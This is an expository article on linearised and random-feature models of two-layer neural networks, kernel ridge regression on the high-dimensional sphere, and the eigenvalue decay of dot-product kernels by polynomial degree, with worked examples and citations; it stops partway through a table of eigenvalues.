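# Linearised and random-feature models of neural networks in high dimension, and their place in the theory of kernel overfitting

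## Background: kernel regression when the dimension is large

Kernel regression estimates an unknown function from noisy examples of its values. Statisticians have used it for decades, and since 2018 it has also served as a simplified model of neural networks. When a network has very many neurons, training can change its weights so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. With infinitely many neurons, that linear model becomes kernel regression. Such models are much easier to analyse than the networks. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) worked out what these models learn when each input has many coordinates. Their analysis also bears on the older statistical question of how much fitting the errors in the data harms a model's predictions.

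### Regression and the ridge penalty

A regression problem starts from n training examples. Example i consists of an input x_i, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y_i, which is a single number. An unknown function f produces the labels, with random error on top:

y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i.

The noise ε_i has mean zero and variance τ² and does not depend on the input. The task is to find a function f̂ that approximates f.

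The training error is the average of (y_i − f̂(x_i))² over the n examples, and anyone who holds the data can compute it. The test error is the expected value of (y − f̂(x))² for a fresh example, and this is what matters in use. Because the noise in a fresh label has nothing to do with f̂, the test error splits into two parts:

test error = E[(f(x) − f̂(x))²] + τ².

No method can remove the τ² term. Most theorems in this field are about the rest of the error, the excess error, which is sometimes called "test error".

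The simplest useful f̂ is a weighted sum of features. Choose p functions of the input, write φ(x) for the list of their p values, and predict with f̂(x) = ⟨b, φ(x)⟩, the inner product of φ(x) with a list of weights b. Ridge regression picks the b that minimises

Σ_i (y_i − ⟨b, φ(x_i)⟩)² + λ‖b‖².

The parameter λ ≥ 0 controls how strongly large weights are penalised. Some papers, including *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), divide the sum by n, so their λ must be multiplied by n to match the one here.

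Now stack the n feature lists as the rows of a matrix Φ, and let y stand for the column of labels. Calculus gives the minimiser as b̂ = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)^(-1) Φᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Since Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI) = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ, the same weights also have the form

b̂ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)^(-1) y.

The matrix to invert now has n rows rather than p, which helps a great deal when p is huge.

When there are more features than examples, the n equations ⟨b, φ(x_i)⟩ = y_i typically have infinitely many solutions b. Each solution interpolates the data, meaning that it fits every training label exactly, but the solutions can disagree badly at other inputs. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression converges to the solution with the smallest ‖b‖, the minimum-norm interpolator. This limit is a linear combination of the training feature vectors. Any other solution differs from it by a vector v with ⟨v, φ(x_i)⟩ = 0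 for every i, so v is perpendicular to the limit and, by Pythagoras' theorem, adds ‖v‖² to the squared norm.

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) point out in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* that gradient descent, which lowers the training error in small steps, converges to this minimum-norm solution when the weights start at zero, even without an explicit requirement that the norm be small. Each step adds a linear combination of the training feature vectors, so the weights never gain a component perpendicular to those vectors.

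### Kernels

In the n-row form of the ridge solution, the features affect predictions only through inner products with one another. Define K(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩. The prediction becomes

f̂(x) = K(x,·)(K + λI)^(-1) y,

where K(x,·) is the row of n values K(x, x_i), and the K inside the bracket is the n × n matrix of values K(x_i, x_j). This is kernel ridge regression, or KRR. Since the formula never mentions the features individually, there can be infinitely many of them.

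The equivalence can be checked by hand in a small example. Let each input be a single number with three features, φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²). The inner product of φ(x) and φ(x') is 1 + 2xx' + x²x'² = (1 + xx')². The two training examples are x = 1 with label 3 and x = −1 with label 1.

Ridge regression on the features minimises

(3 − b₁ − √2·b₂ − b₃)² + (1 − b₁ + √2·b₂ − b₃)² + λ(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²).

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives b₁ = b₃ = 4/(4 + λ) and b₂ = 2√2/(4 + λ), so f̂(x) = 4(1 + x + x²)/(4 + λ).

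The kernel method does not compute the weights. The kernel matrix K has (1 + 1)² = 4 on the diagonal and (1 − 1)² = 0 off the diagonal, so applying the inverse of K + λI amounts to dividing by 4 + λ. The row K(x,·) is ((1 + x)², (1 − x)²). Hence f̂(x) = [3(1 + x)² + (1 − x)²]/(4 + λ), which expands to the same parabola.

At λ = 1 the predictions at the two training inputs are 2.4 and 0.8, pulled towards zero from 3 and 1. At λ = 0 the fit is exact, with f̂(x) = 1 + x + x². The weights of this parabola have squared length 2.5, against 4.5 for the straight line 2 + x, whose weights are (2, 1/√2, 0). The line also passes through both points, and most people would call it simpler, but which function counts as smallest depends on the kernel in use.

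People usually begin with the kernel rather than the features. A kernel can be any symmetric function K for which Σ_ij α_i α_j K(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0 for all points x_i and weights α_i. Two popular choices are the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2σ²) and the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖/σ). Both measure similarity, and their values decrease as the two inputs move apart.

Every such kernel has a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. *Uniform convergence for Gaussian kernel ridge regression* (2025) constructs it by taking all finite sums g(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, z_i), for any points z_i, and adding their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is ‖g‖_K² = Σ_ij α_i α_j K(z_i, z_j). By a theorem of Moore and Aronszajn, recalled in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), each kernel has exactly one such space. If the kernel came from features, ‖g‖_K is the length of the shortest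 weight vector that produces g. In the example above, the interpolating parabola has α = (3/4, 1/4), and the formula gives ‖g‖_K² = 4(9/16 + 1/16) = 2.5, which is the squared length of the shortest weight vector.

This norm is different from the average size of a function, E[g(x)²], which is what the excess error measures. A function can be tiny on average and still have an enormous kernel norm if it wiggles or spikes. For the usual kernels a smaller norm means a smoother function, and Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, accordingly describe KRR as a search for a smooth function that has a small error on the data. In symbols, KRR minimises

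Σ_i (y_i − g(x_i))² + λ‖g‖_K²

over every g in the space. The search has infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer is always a combination of the n functions K(x, x_i), by the Pythagorean argument used for the weights: anything perpendicular to those functions leaves the training predictions alone and only raises the norm.

As λ goes to zero, KRR becomes the minimum-norm interpolator of the kernel, f̂(x) = K(x,·)K^(-1)y, also called ridgeless regression. Kanagawa and colleagues also describe KRR with positive λ as interpolation with an altered kernel. If λ is added to the kernel only when its two arguments are the same observation, interpolating the noisy labels with the new kernel gives the KRR predictions at new inputs. A ridge penalty is therefore equivalent to an extra amount on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, wherever that amount comes from.

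### Inputs on a sphere

The error depends on the distribution of the inputs. The standard model in this literature draws each x_i independently and uniformly from the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. The labels follow y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i as before, where f can be any function with E[f(x)²] finite. Neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, require f to lie in the kernel's function space.

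The distribution of x is the same in every direction, and the radius makes its squared coordinates add up to d, so each coordinate has mean zero and variance one however large d is. Real data seldom have this symmetry, but it makes exact calculation possible.

On this sphere ‖x − x'‖² = 2d − 2⟨x, x'⟩, so the distance between two inputs depends only on their inner product. A Gaussian kernel with σ² = d becomes exp(t − 1), where t = ⟨x, x'⟩/d, and a Laplace kernel with σ = √d becomes exp(−√(2 − 2t)). Both are dot-product kernels, meaning they have the form h(t). Infinitely wide, fully connected networks with standard random initial weights also give dot-product kernels.

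For two independent inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, the cosine t of the angle between them has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 100 the standard deviation is 0.1, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular and lie about √200 ≈ 14 apart. Even among 10,000 random inputs, the nearest one to a new point is typically about 11 away, so a method that predicts by averaging the labels of close neighbours has none to use.

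### Why the classical rates say little

Statisticians have a well-developed theory of how fast the error of regression falls as data accumulate. Charles Stone proved in 1980 that if f has β derivatives, the best possible error at a fixed point shrinks like n^(-β/(2β+d)), a result that *Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression* (2025) places near the start of the subject. Squared, this becomes the familiar rate

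C(d) · n^(-2β/(2β+d)).

It is a minimax rate: it describes the best method's performance on the hardest function in the class.

When d = 100 and β = 2, the exponent is −4/104, or −1/26. The factor n^(-1/26) is 0.70 with 10,000 examples and still 0.49 with 100 million. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 10^26 examples. Ghorbani and colleagues note more generally that bounds of this type guarantee a small fixed error only when n is exponential in d, whereas machine learning typically has d of at least 100 and n between 10^4 and 10^8.

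If the function is much smoother, the classical rate improves. With β = 50 and d = 100, it is n^(-1/2). But the constant C(d), which the classical theory leaves unspecified, can then be very large. A polynomial of degree four in 100 variables has derivatives of every order, but it also has about 4.6 million coefficients, which least squares cannot determine from ten thousand examples. *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) gives a similar warning that the classical rate, which assumes fixed β and d as n goes to infinity, can understate the error when n is not large enough.

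Theorems for kernels have the same weakness, though it is less visible. Zhou and colleagues quote a fixed-dimension rate of n^(-sb/(sb+1)), where b measures how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay (the weights it gives to its basic patterns, from strongest to weakest) and s measures how well f suits the kernel. The rate does not mention d explicitly, but for kernels whose norm measures derivatives, sb equals 2β/d, and substituting that gives Stone's exponent.

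*Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) contrasts this tradition, which assumes a decay law for the eigenvalues, with work that computes them from an explicit kernel and input distribution. This computation is hard, so it has been done in only a few cases, including dot-product kernels on the sphere.

Another approach is to let the number of examples grow as a power of the dimension, n = d^κ, and send d to infinity with κ fixed. At d = 100, the range from 10^4 to 10^8 examples corresponds to κ between 2 and 4. (Many papers, including that of Zhou and colleagues, write γ for this exponent.) The question in this polynomial regime is how much error remains at a given κ, and for which functions, since nobody expects the error to vanish for every f. Ghorbani and colleagues ask this for each f separately rather than for the worst f in a class, so they can show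 that a kernel method fails on a particular function that a neural network learns.

The same regime is a natural place to study noise. According to *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021), most classic textbooks warn that a model that fits noisy data too well will predict badly. Yet Belkin and colleagues found that kernel machines that fit every label, including randomly corrupted ones, classified new examples nearly as well as the noise allowed. In one experiment in *Fit without fear* (2021), a Laplace-kernel machine stayed close to the best possible error with 80% of the labels corrupted.

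## How a wide network becomes a linear model

The simplest neural network that learns its own features has two layers. It computes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩), with i running from 1 to N.

Each of the N hidden neurons takes the inner product of the input with its own d weights w_i and applies a fixed activation function σ, often the ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0). The network outputs the sum of the results, weighted by the output weights a_i. Gradient descent adjusts all N(d + 1) weights from a random start. Because w_i is inside σ, the training error is not convex in the weights, and in general no formula gives the result of training. If the weights end close to their starting values, however, the network is approximately linear in them, and training can again be approximated by ridge regression.

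### The expansion and its two parts

Write a_i⁰ and w_i⁰ for the random starting values and Δa_i and Δw_i for the changes during training. To first order, a single neuron then contributes

a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) ≈ a_i⁰ σ(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩) + Δa_i σ(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩) + a_i⁰ ⟨Δw_i, x⟩ σ'(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩).

To first order in the weight changes Δa_i and Δw_i, the network is f ≈ f_0 + Σ_i Δa_i σ(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩) + Σ_i a_i⁰ ⟨Δw_i, x⟩ σ'(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩), where f_0 is the untrained network. The terms left out contain products of two or more changes.

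The sum with Δa_i is the random-feature (RF) model. Its features are the outputs of N random neurons, so it has N free parameters. The sum with Δw_i is the neural tangent (NT) model. Each neuron supplies d features, the coordinates of x multiplied by σ'(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩), so the model has Nd parameters. With d = 100 and N = 1,000, RF has 1,000 parameters and NT has 100,000. Many authors use "neural tangent" for the two sums together, but Ghorbani and colleagues separate them because the RF part is much smaller.

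Both models are linear in their parameters, though not in x, so the theory of ridge regression on features applies to them. The only complication is that the linear model has to fit y_i − f_0(x_i) instead of y_i, where f_0 is the output of the untrained network. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) make f_0 exactly zero by initialising the neurons in pairs with the same input weights and opposite output weights.

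### Why the weights stay close to the start

The expansion is useful only if the changes are small, which depends on the scale of the output. We put a factor 1/√N in front of the sum, and draw each a_i⁰ from a standard Gaussian and each coordinate of w_i⁰ from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. For inputs x of norm √d, each ⟨w_i⁰, x⟩ then has variance one.

To fit the labels, training must change the output by order one. If each of the N neurons changes by about 1/√N in a coordinated direction, the output changes by N · (1/√N) · (1/√N) = 1, where one factor of 1/√N is the output scaling. A network with 10,000 neurons needs to shift each output weight by only about 0.01. The terms that the linearisation neglects are products of two such changes, and they sum to about N · (1/√N) · (1/√N)² = 1/√N, which is also about 0.01 for this network. As N grows, the linear part stays of order one and the linearisation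 error vanishes.

With a factor 1/N instead, the same sum gives N · (1/N) · Δ = Δ, so each neuron must move by an amount of order one. The features then change during training, so width alone does not produce a linear model.

Chizat and colleagues showed more generally that any smooth model whose initial output is zero enters the same regime once its output is multiplied by a large enough constant α. For example, the one-weight model α(w² − 1) outputs zero at its starting weight, w = 1. Training it to output 1 gives the exact solution w = √(1 + 1/α), while the linearised model 2α(w − 1) reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2α). At α = 1 these are 1.414 and 1.5. At α = 100 they are 1.0049876 and 1.005, so the weight has moved by 0.005 and the two answers differ by about 0.00001. As α grows, the movement shrinks like 1/α and the discrepancy like 1/α². Chizat and colleagues prove the same two rates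 for gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps) over any fixed training time.

Their test for lazy training compares how much a gradient step lowers the loss with how much it alters the model's derivative. For squared loss, training is lazy when

(distance from the target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than one at the start. In the one-weight example this ratio is 1/(2α). For a two-layer network with a factor s(N) in front of the sum, they bound its average by a multiple of 1/√N + 1/(N·s(N)). Both terms vanish for s = 1/√N, but for s = 1/N the second one stays at one.

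### The tangent kernel and the falling loss

Small moves also have to stay small until the loss is near zero, which may take a long time. The standard argument follows the predictions instead of the weights. Let θ stand for all the weights and ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of f(x) with respect to them. Gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors changes θ at the rate −Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)∇f(x_i), so by the chain rule the prediction at any input x changes at the rate

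−Σ_i K_t(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i), where K_t(x, x') = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x')⟩.

This is exact at every width. K_t is the tangent kernel at time t, and in general it changes as the weights move. If it stayed fixed, the training errors would obey a linear differential equation. The error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue μ_j would shrink like exp(−μ_j t), and the training loss would fall at least as fast as exp(−2μt), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue. At the end of training, the network would equal f_0 plus the ridgeless kernel fit of y − f_0.

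The proof that K_t barely drifts in a wide network has a circular look but is sound:

1. Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix has stayed above μ/2 so far, where μ is now its value at the start. Then the training errors have shrunk at least as fast as exp(−μt/2).
2. The weights move at a speed proportional to the remaining errors. Adding up an exponentially shrinking speed gives a finite total distance, proportional to 1/μ. For fixed data, this distance does not grow with N.
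3. With a smooth activation, moving the weights by a given distance changes the derivatives ∇f by about that distance divided by √N, up to logarithmic factors. The kernel matrix therefore changes by at most a multiple of 1/(μ√N).
4. If N is large enough, that change is less than μ/2. The smallest eigenvalue can then never fall to μ/2, and the supposition in step 1 holds for the whole of training.

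In this crude form the required width grows like 1/μ⁴. Two nearly identical inputs make μ tiny, so whether the argument applies depends on the data as well as the width. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a version of the argument that doesn't involve training dynamics. They show that if the derivatives change slowly enough near the initial weights, some set of weights close to the solution of the linearised equations fits every label exactly.

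Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this kernel and proved that, as a fully connected network of any depth grows wider, the kernel at initialisation converges to a non-random limit and stays there throughout training. The proof fixes the data set and sends the layer widths to infinity one after another, so it doesn't show how wide a network must be for the limit to be accurate. The result about training also assumes a smooth activation. In a simulation with four-layer ReLU networks, 200 steps of gradient descent visibly inflated the kernel at width 500 but barely changed it at width 10,000. On 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, the kernel's largest eigenvalue was 0.0457, with a nearly constant eigenfunction. The second largest was 0.00108, so the limit theory predicts that the error along its eigenfunction decays about 42 times more slowly.

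Several papers from 2018 and 2019 gave explicit widths, including those by Li and Liang; Simon Du with two sets of co-authors; Allen-Zhu, Li and Song; and Zou and colleagues. They proved that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero exponentially fast, with the weights hardly moving, once the width N exceeds some threshold that depends on n and d. In early 2020 Ghorbani and colleagues reported that the threshold had come down steadily over the previous year. These thresholds are now mainly of historical interest. They were sufficient conditions for the proofs, and how wide a network must be to match the test error of its infinite-width limit is a separate question with a sharper answer.

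### The limiting kernels

Suppose the linear description holds, and let N go to infinity. With a factor 1/√N on the RF features, the inner product of two feature vectors is an average over neurons:

(1/N) Σ_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) σ(⟨w_i, x'⟩).

By the law of large numbers, it converges to the expectation over a single random neuron. For inputs of length √d, the numbers ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨w, x'⟩ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and their covariance is ⟨x, x'⟩/d = t. Such a pair can be built from two independent standard Gaussians G₁ and G₂ as G₁ and tG₁ + √(1 − t²)·G₂. The RF kernel is therefore

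h_RF(t) = E[σ(G₁) σ(tG₁ + √(1 − t²)·G₂)].

The NT features contain x itself, which contributes a factor ⟨x, x'⟩. After division by d, the kernel is

h_NT(t) = t · E[σ'(G₁) σ'(tG₁ + √(1 − t²)·G₂)].

Neither formula mentions d. Ghorbani and colleagues draw the w_i uniformly from the unit sphere, which gives the same kernels as d grows.

For the ReLU, both expectations have closed forms. Write t = cos θ and put (G₁, G₂) in polar coordinates, with radius R and angle ω. The Gaussian pair becomes R cos ω and R cos(ω − θ). The angle is uniform, R is independent of it, and E[R²] = 2. Both numbers are positive when ω lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of length π − θ, and outside that arc the product of the two ReLUs is zero. Hence

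h_RF(t) = (1/π) ∫ cos ω cos(ω − θ) dω, taken over the arc,

which works out to

h_RF(t) = [√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t)] / (2π).

The derivative of the ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the expectation in h_NT is simply the probability of landing in the arc, and

h_NT(t) = t(π − arccos t) / (2π).

At t = 1 the RF kernel equals 1/2, which is the mean of max(G, 0)², and at t = −1 it is zero because ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨w, x'⟩ then have opposite signs, so the neuron's output is zero for one of the two inputs. Near t = 0, where almost all pairs of random inputs lie in high dimension, the expansion is

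h_RF(t) = 1/(2π) + t/4 + t²/(4π) + t⁴/(48π) + …

With t = 0.1, a typical value for d = 100, the first two terms give 0.1842 and the exact value is 0.1850, so the kernel is nearly linear for a typical pair of inputs. The series has no odd powers above the first because the ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even function. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this special case in their simulations by using a shifted ReLU, max(u − 0.5, 0).

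The step sizes determine how the two kernels combine. If gradient descent uses the same step size for all the weights, the NT part contributes d times as strongly as the RF part, since ‖x‖² = d. Misiakiewicz and Montanari observe that training both layers of the linearised model gives nearly the same result as training the first layer alone.

### Why depth does not change the form of the kernel

The kernels h_RF and h_NT depend on the inputs only through t. The same is true of the corresponding kernels for a fully connected network of any depth, if the random weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a variance that depends only on the layer.

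Let W₁ be the matrix of first-layer weights and O any rotation of the input space. Feeding the network Ox instead of x replaces W₁x by W₁Ox. The matrix W₁O has the same distribution as W₁, because rotating a vector of independent Gaussians of equal variance gives another such vector. Later layers receive the input only through this product, so their contribution to the expected tangent kernel is the same for x and x' as for Ox and Ox'. The first layer's contribution contains the extra factor ⟨x, x'⟩, which a rotation does not change. The expected kernel is therefore unchanged when both inputs are rotated together, so it depends only on their lengths and inner product. On a sphere the lengths are fixed, so the kernel reduces to h(t).

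Jacot and colleagues give the infinite-width kernel explicitly, layer by layer. If Σ_L is the covariance of the outputs of a random network with L layers and Θ_L is its tangent kernel, then

Θ_(L+1) = Θ_L · Σ̇_(L+1) + Σ_(L+1).

Here Σ_(L+1) is the expectation of σ(u)σ(v), where (u, v) is a Gaussian pair with covariance Σ_L, and Σ̇_(L+1) is the same expectation with σ' in place of σ. The last layer's weights contribute the term Σ_(L+1), and all earlier weights contribute the product with Σ̇_(L+1). With one hidden layer and no bias terms, the recursion starts from t and gives h_NT(t) + h_RF(t). Each further layer applies more Gaussian expectations, and the result is still a function of t.

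A theorem that holds for every dot-product kernel covers lazily trained fully connected networks of any fixed depth. Misiakiewicz and Montanari conclude that depth seems to matter little for such networks in high dimension. The argument does not cover convolutional networks, which apply one small filter at every position in an image, because a general rotation mixes distant pixels.

### Random features before 2018

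The RF model is much older than the tangent kernel. Ghorbani and colleagues trace it to Radford Neal's 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which used networks with random weights to define a prior distribution over functions. As the width grows, the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. For a two-layer network like the one above, their covariance is h_RF(t). If only the output weights are fitted to the data, the posterior mean prediction in this limit is the KRR prediction with kernel h_RF and a penalty λ equal to the noise variance.

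In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht used random features to reduce the computation that kernel methods require. A kernel matrix for a million examples has 10^12 entries. If the kernel is the average of φ(x)φ(x') over random functions φ, a few thousand sampled functions can approximate it, and storing the values of 5,000 functions on a million examples takes only 5 × 10^9 numbers. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2σ²), suitable functions are √2·cos(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where b is a uniformly random angle and the coordinates of w are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/σ². Averaging the product of two such features over b leaves cos(⟨w, x − x'⟩), and averaging that over w gives the kernel exactly. Rahimi and Recht started with a kernel and approximated it with a finite number N of features, whereas the lazy-training papers started with a finite network and derived a kernel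 from it.

### Where the linear description fails

The networks people use are often not lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and multiplied the output by factors from 1 to 10^7. Accuracy dropped as the factor grew, then levelled off. Widened versions of two standard architectures, VGG-11 and ResNet, reached test accuracies of 89.7% and 91.0% in ordinary training but only 61.7% and 56.7% at the largest factor. Older methods with fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%. Part of the gap comes from poor optimisation, since the linearised networks fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned kernel, with eigenvalues so small that some errors hardly shrink. A linearised network designed to avoid this problem had reached 77.4%, still well short of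 ordinary training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), likewise describes practical networks as often far from the kernel limit, with internal features that adapt to the task.

Changing the loss function can also break the description. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which compares the probabilities a network assigns to the classes with target probabilities. If the target gives probability one to the correct class, only infinitely large outputs minimise the loss, so the weights keep moving away from their starting values and the linearisation eventually fails at any finite width. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that this can be fixed either by penalising the squared distance of the weights from their starting values or by using a target that gives every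 class a positive probability. With two classes and targets of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, the loss is lowest when the outputs differ by log 19 ≈ 2.9, which the network can reach with a small change in its weights.

Under either condition, the gap between the network and its linearisation stays below a multiple of (log N)^c/√N throughout training, where c depends on the architecture. The theorem assumes a smooth activation and a fixed number of examples. The limit is no longer kernel ridge regression. With the penalty, it minimises cross-entropy plus a kernel-norm penalty, so formulas derived for squared loss do not apply.

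Attention, the operation in transformers that mixes information between items in a sequence, raises a different difficulty. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) study a simplified version with no trainable weights, followed by a two-layer ReLU network. The attention step replaces the data matrix X, whose rows are the training inputs, with XXᵀX. This changes the matrix of inner products between inputs from G = XXᵀ to G³, which cubes its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue. Their width requirement includes the sixth power of the original condition number, multiplied by n log n. The condition numbers are about 1,000 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10, so the required widths exceed 10^24 and 10^29.

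These figures are weaker evidence than the title suggests. The derivation starts from an upper bound on the approximation error, so it gives a sufficient width but does not rule out a smaller one. It also assumes nearly perpendicular inputs, whereas images of digits overlap heavily because their ink is in the same central region. The identity with G³ holds before each row is rescaled to unit length, a step used in practice.

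For the plain two-layer ReLU network, Minoza and colleagues found that the distance between the trained network and its infinite-width prediction shrank steadily with width. With the attention step, as width increased, the distance went up and down on MNIST and grew on CIFAR-10. Several tools for estimating how much each training example influenced a prediction assume a nearly constant kernel. When Minoza and colleagues perturbed the images slightly, the estimated influence of the most important examples changed sign two to nine times as often in the attention model as in the plain ReLU network.

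## Polynomial degrees and the eigenvalues of a dot-product kernel

The RF and NT kernels, and the kernels of deeper fully connected networks, all have the form h(t) with t = ⟨x, x'⟩/d. When the inputs are uniform on the sphere, any such kernel has one eigenvalue for each polynomial degree. In high dimension, each eigenvalue is usually smaller than that of the previous degree by a factor of order d. The theorems about what these models learn depend on this decay.

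### Splitting a function by degree

Two functions f and g are orthogonal if E[f(x)g(x)] = 0. The degree-0 functions are the constants, and the degree-1 functions are the linear combinations of the coordinates x_1, …, x_d. In general, the degree-k functions are the polynomials of degree k that are orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. These are the spherical harmonics. Every f with finite E[f(x)²] is a sum f_0 + f_1 + f_2 + …, where f_k is a degree-k function. Because these parts are orthogonal, E[f²] is the sum of the E[f_k²]. The sum P≤ℓ f = f_0 + … + f_ℓ is the best approximation of f by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, and P>ℓ f is the remainder.

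The cubic x_1³ is not a spherical harmonic, because E[x_1³ · x_1] = 3d/(d + 2) is nonzero. At d = 100 it splits into the linear part 2.94x_1 and the degree-3 part x_1³ − 2.94x_1. The linear part accounts for 8.65 of the total E[x_1⁶] = 14.14, so a method that learned only that part would capture 61% of the cubic's second moment. The product x_1x_2x_3, by contrast, has no lower-degree part.

To count the spherical harmonics of degree k, start with the monomials of that degree, products such as x_1²x_2. On the sphere x_1² + … + x_d² equals the constant d, so any polynomial with that sum as a factor really has a lower degree. Subtracting these gives the formula in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020):

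B(d,k) = C(d+k−1, k) − C(d+k−3, k−2),

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the second term is zero for k < 2. For d = 100 there are 100 independent functions of degree 1, 5,050 − 1 = 5,049 of degree 2, and 171,700 − 100 = 171,600 of degree 3.

For fixed k and large d, B(d,k) is close to d^k/k!, because most monomials multiply k different coordinates and their order doesn't matter. This gives 5,000 and 166,667 for degrees 2 and 3. The approximation is worse at high degree, and at degree 10 the true number is about 1.5 times the estimate. When d is large, most of the independent polynomials of degree at most k come from degree k itself. On this sphere, the polynomials of degree at most 3 form a space of dimension 176,750, of which degree 3 supplies 97%. Hence, as *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) notes, the number of independent polynomials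 of degree at most k is also about d^k/k!.

### One eigenvalue per degree

A kernel K turns a function f into another function, whose value at x is E[K(x, x')f(x')], an average of f weighted by similarity to x. If the result is ξf, then f is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ξ.

Choose an orthonormal basis Y_k1, Y_k2, … of the degree-k harmonics, meaning that they are orthogonal to one another and have mean square one. The sum

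Σ_s Y_ks(x) Y_ks(x')

is the same for every orthonormal basis. Rotating the inputs turns one such basis into another, because a rotation changes neither degrees nor averages. The sum therefore has the same value at a rotated pair of inputs as at the original pair, so it depends only on t. It equals B(d,k)·Q_k(t), where Q_k is a polynomial of degree k with Q_k(1) = 1, called a Gegenbauer polynomial. The first three are 1, t and (dt² − 1)/(d − 1).

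The Q_k are orthogonal under the distribution of t, and any reasonable h is a combination of them. Write the coefficient of Q_k in h as ξ_k B(d,k). Then

K(x, x') = Σ_k ξ_k Σ_s Y_ks(x) Y_ks(x').

Applying this kernel to any Y_ks returns ξ_k Y_ks, so all harmonics of degree k share the eigenvalue ξ_k. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) derives the same result from the classical Funk–Hecke formula. All dot-product kernels on the sphere thus have the same eigenfunctions and differ only in their eigenvalues ξ_k. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns x_1x_2 into (x_1² − x_2²)/2, so these two functions have the same eigenvalue for every such kernel. If some input directions are more likely than others, rotation changes the input distribution and the argument fails.

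The expansion also shows what each function costs in the kernel norm. The kernel's features are √ξ_k · Y_ks, so

‖f‖_K² = Σ_k E[f_k²]/ξ_k.

A function whose degree has a small eigenvalue has a large norm, so KRR penalises it heavily. If ξ_k = 0, the kernel's function space contains no functions of degree k.

### How large the eigenvalues are

Since E[Q_k(t)²] = 1/B(d,k), multiplying the expansion of h by Q_k and averaging gives ξ_k = E[h(t)Q_k(t)]. If h is a power series in t, its terms below t^k contribute nothing to ξ_k, because Q_k is orthogonal to them. A typical t is about 1/√d, so t^k is about d^(-k/2). A typical value of Q_k is 1/√B(d,k), which is also of order d^(-k/2), so the product of t^k and Q_k is of order d^(-k).

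A classical identity, Rodrigues' formula, makes this exact. It expresses Q_k times the probability density of t as a constant times the k-th derivative of (1 − t²)^(k+(d−3)/2). Ghorbani and colleagues use it to integrate by parts, and k such steps move the derivatives onto h. The result is

ξ_k = E[h^(k)(s)] / [d(d+2)⋯(d+2k−2)],

where h^(k) is the k-th derivative and s is the cosine between two random inputs in d + 2k dimensions. As d grows, s concentrates at zero, so

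ξ_k ≈ h^(k)(0)/d^k.

There are about d^k/k! eigenfunctions with this eigenvalue. The total weight of degree k, ξ_k B(d,k), therefore tends to a constant,

c_k = h^(k)(0)/k!,

which is simply the coefficient of t^k in the power series of h. Setting t = 1 in the expansion of h shows that the total weights add up to h(1).

For h(t) = e^t, which is e times the Gaussian kernel with σ² = d, the constants are c_k = 1/k!. At d = 100 the exact formula gives:

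| Degree k | Eigenvalue ξ_k | Multiplicity B(100,k) | Total weight | Limit c_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0050 | 1 | 1.005 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.010049 | 100 | 1.005 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0000985 | 5,049 | 0.497 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.000000947 | 171,600 | 0.163 | 0.167 |

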